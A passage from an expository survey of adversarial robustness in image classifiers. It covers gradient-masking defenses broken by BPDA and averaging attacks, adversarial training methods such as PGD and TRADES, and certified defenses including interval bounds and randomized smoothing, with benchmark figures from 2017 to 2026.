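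This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), after the backward pass, the part of the computation that produces gradients. For operations that change the input more than rounding does, the attacker substitutes a similar smooth function. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but they point in a useful direction often enough for the attack to succeed. The exact operation has to stay in the forward pass, because when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both directions, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether.

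### The defenses of ICLR 2018

These three researchers developed BPDA for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, their 2018 study of defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to the paper's conference talk, ICLR had accepted 13 papers on defenses that year. The study covers all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Because it included every such paper, nobody could say the researchers had picked easy targets.

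Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking, and the study distinguishes three kinds by their cause:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations with no useful slope, like the rounding above. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. One defense resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position can be useless for the next.
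- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN first use a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. Computing a gradient through all those steps gives numbers that are close to zero or enormous.

To attack a defense that relies on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average, as Athalye and colleagues had done with the viewpoints of their 3D-printed turtle. Ten draws per step were enough against one defense that randomly switches off neurons. The developers of the resizing defense had considered an attack over many more random patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The averaging attack reduced their classifier's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only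 if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

For the long computations, BPDA worked again: the attacker runs the whole cleaning process forward and treats it as if it did nothing on the way back. These are the results for the seven defenses:

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
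| Detector based on distances to neighboring images | not proposed as a defense | 5% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | over 95% | 55% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the datasets and budgets differ. Defense-GAN, which its developers had tested on MNIST, was the only defense that was just partly broken. The researchers found adversarial digits that the generative model could produce, so a perfect cleaning step would leave them unchanged. The real cleaning step was imprecise and changed the digits slightly, which made many of the attacks fail. The detector is also a borderline case because its developers told the researchers that they had never meant it as a defense.

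Thermometer encoding also had a stronger version, which added adversarial training. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. Their own results included a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who cannot. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

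*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs that a test is flawed: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or allowing larger changes to the image does not help the attacker. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can turn the image into anything.

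According to the text of a Wired article carried by Zeus News, Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, announced on a web page that the seven defenses had been broken three days after ICLR published its selection in January 2018. The presentations were not due until April. The defenses had been public for somewhat longer than three days, since ICLR makes submissions public while they are under review. The study later won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference.

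In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credits the ICLR papers with a serious effort at evaluation, which took up about half of most of them. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain these failures. But the developers of a defense have little reason to keep looking for a better attack once the known ones fail.

The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the researchers measured 15%. The other, by Madry and coauthors, kept 47% accuracy at the full budget of 8/255, and the researchers could not refute its developers' claims with any of their new techniques.

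Even this success was small by the standards of computer security. Carlini compared machine learning with cryptography, where designers aim to limit an attacker's chance of success to one in 2^128 and call a cipher broken if someone doubles that chance. In machine learning, a good defense let the attacker succeed about half the time, and researchers called a defense broken when the attacker always succeeded.

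## 2017 to 2020: adversarial training, the empirical defense that held

The defense that kept 47% accuracy in the ICLR 2018 tests extended an idea from 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their one-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained against a much stronger attack. Their paper appeared in June 2017, three and a half years after the first report of the weakness. The network that led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 used the same kind of training.

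### The min-max objective and one round of training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues wanted parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

minimize over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimization around it is training. Statisticians have studied objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Nobody can solve either half exactly for a useful network, so the program approximates both. On CIFAR-10, with brightness from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, one round goes like this:

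1. Take a batch of training images and change every number in them by a random amount between −8 and 8. These changes are the starting δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut off whatever exceeds the budget: δ ← clip(δ + 2 · sign(gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to x), −8, 8).
3. Repeat step 2 until the attack has taken seven steps.
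4. Hold δ fixed and update the parameters on the altered images, with the original correct labels: θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to θ).

The first three steps are the PGD attack. Suppose one brightness value is 120 and the random start moves it to 117. If brightening keeps raising the loss, the attack takes it to 119, 121, 123, 125, 127 and then 128, the most the budget allows.

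Step 4 holds δ fixed, even though the worst-case δ changes when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the exact worst case, because the gradient with δ held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the loss has kinks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

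The method is slow because every attack step needs its own gradient, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With ten steps, a common choice in later work, each update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly ten times as long. The steps also have to run one after another, because each starts where the last one ended. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) puts the running time of the original CIFAR-10 code on a single graphics card at 4,966 minutes, almost three and a half days.

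### Why the result was credible

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They called this "still far from satisfactory", but wrote that their findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach". On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, accuracy was still 89.3% when PGD took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

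Network size mattered because the classifier has to keep a whole box of permitted images, not just a single point, on the right side of its boundary, and that takes a more complicated boundary. Small networks trained against PGD ended up putting every image in the same class. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard network ten times wider.

A better attack might have found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. To test this, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. The paper conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

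*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that seriously tested the conjecture. AutoAttack reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 44.04%, which is 1.8 percentage points below the original figure and 3 points below the 47.04% that other researchers had measured with PGD. Of the 49 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than 10 points from their reported accuracy, including eight that lost more than 30. One defense that had seemed much better than Mądry's fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, far below the Mądry network's accuracy under the same attacks.

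Three years of better attacks lowered accuracy by only two or three points, as one would expect if PGD had already found nearly all the adversarial examples. The results of the individual attacks also fit this explanation. The best gradient-based attack reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 44.28%, while the one attack that uses no gradients reduced it only to 53.10%. Against another defense in the same test, the gradient-free attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 20.44% compared with 32.34% for the best gradient-based attack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

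For very small networks, researchers could check PGD's estimates against exact robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues did this for a small MNIST network trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.1, its exact robust accuracy was 96.7% and the PGD estimate was 97.66%, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for about one image in a hundred. The exact calculation took too long at a budget of 0.3 or on larger datasets, so for CIFAR-10 the evidence is still a long series of attacks that improved little on PGD.

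### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two kinds. Some images are wrong before anyone touches them. Others are right, but so close to the boundary that a permitted change pushes them across. For the Mądry network, by its original figures, the first kind is 12.7% of test images and the second 41.5%. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term in the loss:

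L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · [ the maximum of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if an attacker can change the output by altering the image, whether or not the original output was right. (The attack starts from a little random noise, because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.) The second term uses no label, so it also works on unlabeled images, and extra data later became a main source of progress.

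The weight 1/λ lets the developer choose between the two kinds of accuracy. On a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD, the latter almost ten points more than the Mądry network in the same test. AutoAttack later reduced the PGD figure to 53.08%, again a modest loss. TRADES also won a 2018 contest with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the labels that the networks returned. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found some combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight that produce gradient masking and make the network look more robust than it is.

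### Robust overfitting

Much of the apparent gain from TRADES depended on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images during training. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the training data, when the program first reduced the size of its parameter updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

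They named this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks rarely have the problem, and developers usually train them for as long as they can. The damage was worse on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, where robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training.

The TRADES figure came from a network saved near its peak. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES training run to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They found that plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, did as well as TRADES, and concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent improvements in training methods. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. But AutoAttack also gave the two methods similar scores, 53.42% for early-stopped PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES, though the PGD network was larger.

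Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large parameters, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images. None clearly beat stopping training early. Adding unlabeled images sometimes did, but robust accuracy then varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

The attack takes up most of the computation, so the obvious way to speed up training is to take only one step. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained this way at large budgets had no robustness against PGD. Wong and colleagues made one-step training work with a small change. They started from a random δ within the budget, took one step of 10/255 and cut the result back to 8/255. The resulting network kept 46.06% accuracy against a strong PGD attack, compared with 0.00% for one trained with a full-size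 step from the unaltered image.

They reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original code. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With those same changes, seven-step PGD training reached that accuracy in 17 minutes, so using a single step made training a little under three times faster.

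It also made training unreliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical failure in a network trained with the plain one-step attack. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would have thought the network had become much more robust.

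A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The loss had become so sharply curved that the one-step attack moved in the wrong direction, an unintended form of gradient masking. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where switching off one filter restored most of the score.

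Researchers disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it just makes the average perturbation smaller. A step of 7/255 without a random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.60% with one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps training recover after a collapse. In its key experiment, training without a random start still produced a robust network if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

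With a random start, training still collapses at larger perturbation budgets, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was back to 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by penalizing gradients that point in different directions, but this made single-step training about three times slower and lost much of the time it had saved.

Work on cheaper training continues. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, noticed that the collapse is common in training with the l-infinity norm but not with the l2 norm. They blame gradients concentrated in a few pixels, which they measure as

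(sum of the absolute gradient values)² ÷ (sum of the squared gradient values)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this number is 3,072 if all the values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. When the number is low, their program shifts the training attack toward the l2 norm. They report robustness comparable to earlier remedies, without random noise or an extra penalty. They also write that the fundamental mechanism of the collapse "remains elusive" despite these remedies.

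AutoAttack puts the main methods of these years close together on CIFAR-10, apart from the original network, which was not stopped early, and the single-step one:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Single step with random start | 83.34% | 43.21% |

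The networks differ in size, so small gaps mean little.

### What adversarial training did not fix

The first limit of adversarial training, already visible in the original paper, was lower accuracy on unattacked images. The wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate more than doubled.

The second limit is that the network learns to resist the changes it trains on. Training only against l-infinity changes leaves out the large changes to a few pixel values that an l2 budget allows, and those that a small rotation causes at edges.

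*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type did not reliably carry over to the others. Training against elastic deformations, which warp the image, sometimes reduced robustness to other attacks. The paper also notes that small rotations and shifts still fool networks hardened against l-infinity changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a test for ImageNet networks that includes four new attacks, and found that existing defenses gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks".

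Robustness to one kind of attack may conflict with robustness to another, which would limit what training on every kind at once can achieve. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict exists in an artificial task with two classes. One input feature is a strong clue to the class, and many others are weak clues. Small l-infinity changes can overwhelm the weak clues, so a classifier that is robust to them has to rely on the strong one. But a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong clue to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores those positions is safe from shifts but has only the weak clues left. In this task, robustness to one kind of change nearly excludes robustness to the other. Real images offer many more clues, so the proof shows that such a conflict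 is possible, not how severe it is in practice.

Measurements on real networks are still discouraging. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve, which is possible because the attacker steers the network away from the right answer. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case robustness across several norms was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

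An attacker has a lot of freedom even within a single norm. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and attacks under it tend to make large changes to a few numbers. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped each change at 32/255 or less and let the attacks spread the rest of the budget over more of the image. Against ordinary networks, the capped attacks typically kept 97% of their success. The cap's effect was less uniform on adversarially trained networks, so a result for one form of l1 attack may not hold for another.

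A more recent approach is to keep updating the network as new attacks appear. Talluri cites 2025 work by Dai and colleagues on continual robust training, which adds new attacks one after another and penalizes changes in the logits to preserve resistance to the earlier ones. They tested more than 100 combinations of attacks, but the method does not guarantee resistance to a kind of attack the network has not yet trained on.

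## 2017 to 2026: certified defenses and what they can prove

Testing an adversarially trained classifier can't rule out that an untried attack would defeat it. Certified defenses replace the test with a proof that no change to the image within a set size limit alters the classifier's answer.

Most of these proofs either calculate limits on the network's outputs over all permitted inputs or use randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing turns the classifier into a majority vote over noisy copies of the image and proves that the winner of the vote can't change.

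### Bounding a network's outputs

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget that lets each change by up to 0.1. It has two hidden units, a and b, and one score:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

score = b − 2a

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and is a standard part of image classifiers. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The unaltered input gives a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and a score of 0.7, so the answer is "cat". The ranges then pass through the network like this:

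1. The inputs run from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The ReLU cuts off the negative part, so a lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and so does b.
4. The score is at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

The whole range is positive, which proves that no permitted change can make the network label the cat a dog. These are interval bounds, and computing them takes little more work than running the network twice.

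Interval bounds are also loose. The lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The calculation gave 0.1 because it combined the smallest b, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest a, which requires x₁ = 0.6. At a budget of 0.15, the true minimum is still positive, at 0.1, so the input is safe, but the interval bound falls to −0.2 and the method can't prove it. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

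A convex relaxation reduces the slack by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The bend in the ReLU makes this hard, so the method uses a straight line that lies on or above the bent curve. At a budget of 0.15, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and the line through the curve's two end points gives a ≤ (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Putting this into the score gives

score ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (4/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

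The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.25, where it equals 0.1. The relaxation therefore certifies the input that interval bounds could not. In this small network the bound equals the true minimum, but in larger networks it is usually somewhat lower.

Exact methods determine whether any perturbation within a given size limit changes a network's classification of an input, but they are slow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size could be verified only if their training had limited what they could learn. At the time, no method that bounds a network's outputs worked on a network that could perform well on ImageNet.

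A third kind of bound uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the basic rule for a network followed by a simple classifier: if the classifier tolerates any shift of up to r in the network's output, the two together tolerate any change of up to r/L in the image. With r = 0.8 and L = 2, the certified radius is 0.4. Szegedy and colleagues' method gave an upper bound on L of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet, which would reduce the certified radius to about one millionth for the same r.

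Developers therefore have to build or train the network so that L stays small, but not too small, since a network with L = 0 gives the same answer for every image. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so proofs rely on an upper limit. Khan and colleagues instead sampled random points near the training images and penalized the network wherever it magnified a change too much. Their best MNIST classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20. They call this result empirical rather than certified, because random sampling can miss points where the network exceeds the limit.

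In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev wrote in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that methods with exact guarantees scale poorly to large models. In January 2026, *LipNeXt* extended Lipschitz-based certification to networks with a billion parameters, so size alone may no longer be the obstacle.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, RobustBench lists a certified network from ICLR 2020 with only five layers. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its developers proved that for 32.24% of the test images, no change within the budget can cause an error. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images withstood the attack without being proven safe.

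So the proof is nearly as tight as it could be, but the classifier is poor. Its accuracy on unaltered images is lower than the TRADES network's accuracy under attack (53.08%). To make the bounds tight, training has to keep the ranges narrow in every layer, which also limits what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues cite an example in which training with a related method reduced many of the network's filters to exactly zero.

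The best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, but no proof guarantees that figure. The 32.24% result dates from 2020 and is not a current record, since Sun and colleagues list work on certified defenses from nearly every year up to 2026.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the network's inner workings altogether. They start from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to every number in x and asks which class f would choose most often:

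g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable

The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an l2 norm below R can change g's answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If the noise has σ = 0.5, the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up has probability 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The certified radius is half of σ times the difference between these values, or 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

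The proof assumes the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. For a given δ, the worst boundary between the classes is the one that leaves the most of the cloud on the wrong side after the move, and this boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. If 90% of the cloud starts on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the center, a distance of 0.64. After a move of 0.5, about 61% of the cloud is still on the correct side. The share falls to 50% at a move of 0.64, so no smaller move can change the majority.

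The argument holds for any f, including a network of any size. Lecuyer and coauthors had already introduced the same procedure as PixelDP, proved a weaker guarantee for it, and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Li and coauthors then improved the formula, though their guarantee was also weaker than this one. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier gives a different answer just beyond it.

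Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by counting votes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%, and take one minus this limit as p_B.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, report the class and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

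If the class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1, so with 100,000 votes the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

A larger σ raises this ceiling but makes the noisy images harder to recognize. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, measured the effect on ImageNet, using 10,000 copies per image:

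| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid choosing one noise level for all images by having a second smoothed network pick the level for each image. The proof then has to show that an attacker can't change the chosen level either. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 gave 64.4% at radius 0.5 but certified nothing at 2.0.

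### From 16% to 78% on ImageNet

Since the formula can't be improved, most later gains came from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 16% for PixelDP. Refinements such as MACER, a training method that directly enlarges the certified radius, raised this to 57% by 2020.

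In the same year, Salman and coauthors put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. This "denoised smoothing" needed no special classifier but certified only 33%. Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators that learns to remove noise of many strengths. They combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, retrained neither, and certified 71.1%.

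The diffusion model seems to have worked better because it was trained on many noise levels. In a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the classifier recognized 72.3% of the images when the standard diffusion model removed the noise, and 60.1% when a denoiser trained only on noise of that strength did.

Image generators remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used a single step. Their multi-step version produced sharper pictures but invented details that sometimes turned the object into something else. *DensePure* (2022) made several steps useful by adding another vote, in which it denoises every noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each, and takes the most common label. This raised certified accuracy to 77.8%.

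Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, returned to a single denoising step and focused on improving the classifier instead. Denoised images still differ from real photographs, so they used a gradient attack much like PGD to find noise that produces especially misleading denoised images, then trained the classifier on those images. This certified 74% of 100 test images, compared with 68% for a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. With so few test images, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

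| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PixelDP | 33% | 16% |
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% |
| 2020 | MACER | 68% | 57% |
| 2020 | Denoised smoothing | 60% | 33% |
| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 2022 | *DensePure* | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% |

The last three rows are too close to rank. Carlini and colleagues' method, without extra training, scores 71.1% in their own paper, 74.0% in *DensePure*, 62% in Hedayatnia and colleagues' test and 61.0% in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). The tests used different samples of images, and the two low scores came with much smaller classifiers. The scores differ by more than the gains the newer methods report. Still, the large improvements all date from 2019 to 2022, and the 2025 result is no higher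 than the best from 2022.

### How small the guarantees are

An l2 radius of 0.5 is tiny for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture, it allows each to change by 0.0013 on the 0 to 1 scale, about a third of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it can't record such a change. An attacker restricted to whole steps could change about 16,000 of the numbers (11%) by one step each, or a single number by 127 steps.

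A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 4/255, the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet, has an l2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. Researchers seldom report results beyond an l2 radius of 3. At that radius, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of images.

By the same conversion, an l-infinity change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an l2 norm of at most 1.74, so an image with a certified l2 radius of 1.75 is also safe at 8/255. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of the images at this radius, far below the 32.24% that the small five-layer network had reached in 2020 with bounds on its outputs. Randomized smoothing works well for l2 changes but much less well for l-infinity changes.

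The difference grows with d, the number of values in the image, because an l2 radius of R guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to R/√d. Cohen and colleagues answer that larger images also tolerate more noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is still recognizable at a noise level that ruins one of 56 by 56, because neighboring pixels are nearly the same and their noise averages out. Averaging the larger image in blocks of four by four pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and R can be four times larger. But √d is also four times larger, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

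Smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify robustness to other shapes of perturbation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several attempts at this and a series of negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

### The cost of counting votes

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card, and a CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds. Classifying a picture without calculating its radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, the vote was too close on only 1%.

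Diffusion models made certification slower still. With ten steps and 40 repetitions, *DensePure* needs 400 denoising passes for every noisy copy, or four million per image if there are 10,000 copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* timed a reduced version with only five repetitions, and proposed a cheaper method that trains a single network to treat clean and noisy versions of an image alike. These are its measurements on one graphics card, for ImageNet at radius 0.5:

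| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10,000 | 6 seconds | 62.6% |
| Deeper single network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% |
| *DensePure*, five repetitions | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% |

At 52 minutes per image, this 500-image test would take 18 days on one card. The single network takes six seconds per image and comes within two points of that result.

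Two methods from 2026 are designed to avoid most of the counting. One, *RRISE*, trains a second network to predict the result of the vote in one pass, then adjusts its predictions downward using images with known votes. This adjustment, called conformal calibration, gives a guarantee that holds on average over images similar to those used for the adjustment. That is weaker than a guarantee based on each image's own votes, particularly if an attacker chooses the images.

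*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But a calculation on a simplified network proves something about the real one only if it also bounds the error of the simplification.

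### When a certificate is wrong

Certificates from randomized smoothing can be false because the noisy copies may happen to favor one class. At the usual setting, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies.

The second half of that objection seems overstated. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, reducing the permitted risk from 0.1% to 0.0001% with the same number of copies shrinks the radius only from about 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on the permitted risk.

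The classifier in the proof also differs from the one in use. The proof uses exact probabilities, which a working system can only estimate from a limited number of votes. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker can push the vote so close to a tie that the system often returns no label. The certificate is still true, because the correct class keeps its narrow majority.

Bounds on a network's outputs are deterministic, but they depend on the computer's arithmetic. The proofs assume exact numbers, while most networks run in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. If a lower bound on the score is barely above zero, it may be positive only because of rounding, and the running network may give a different answer from the one in the proof. A careful program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which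 takes longer and makes the bounds slightly looser.

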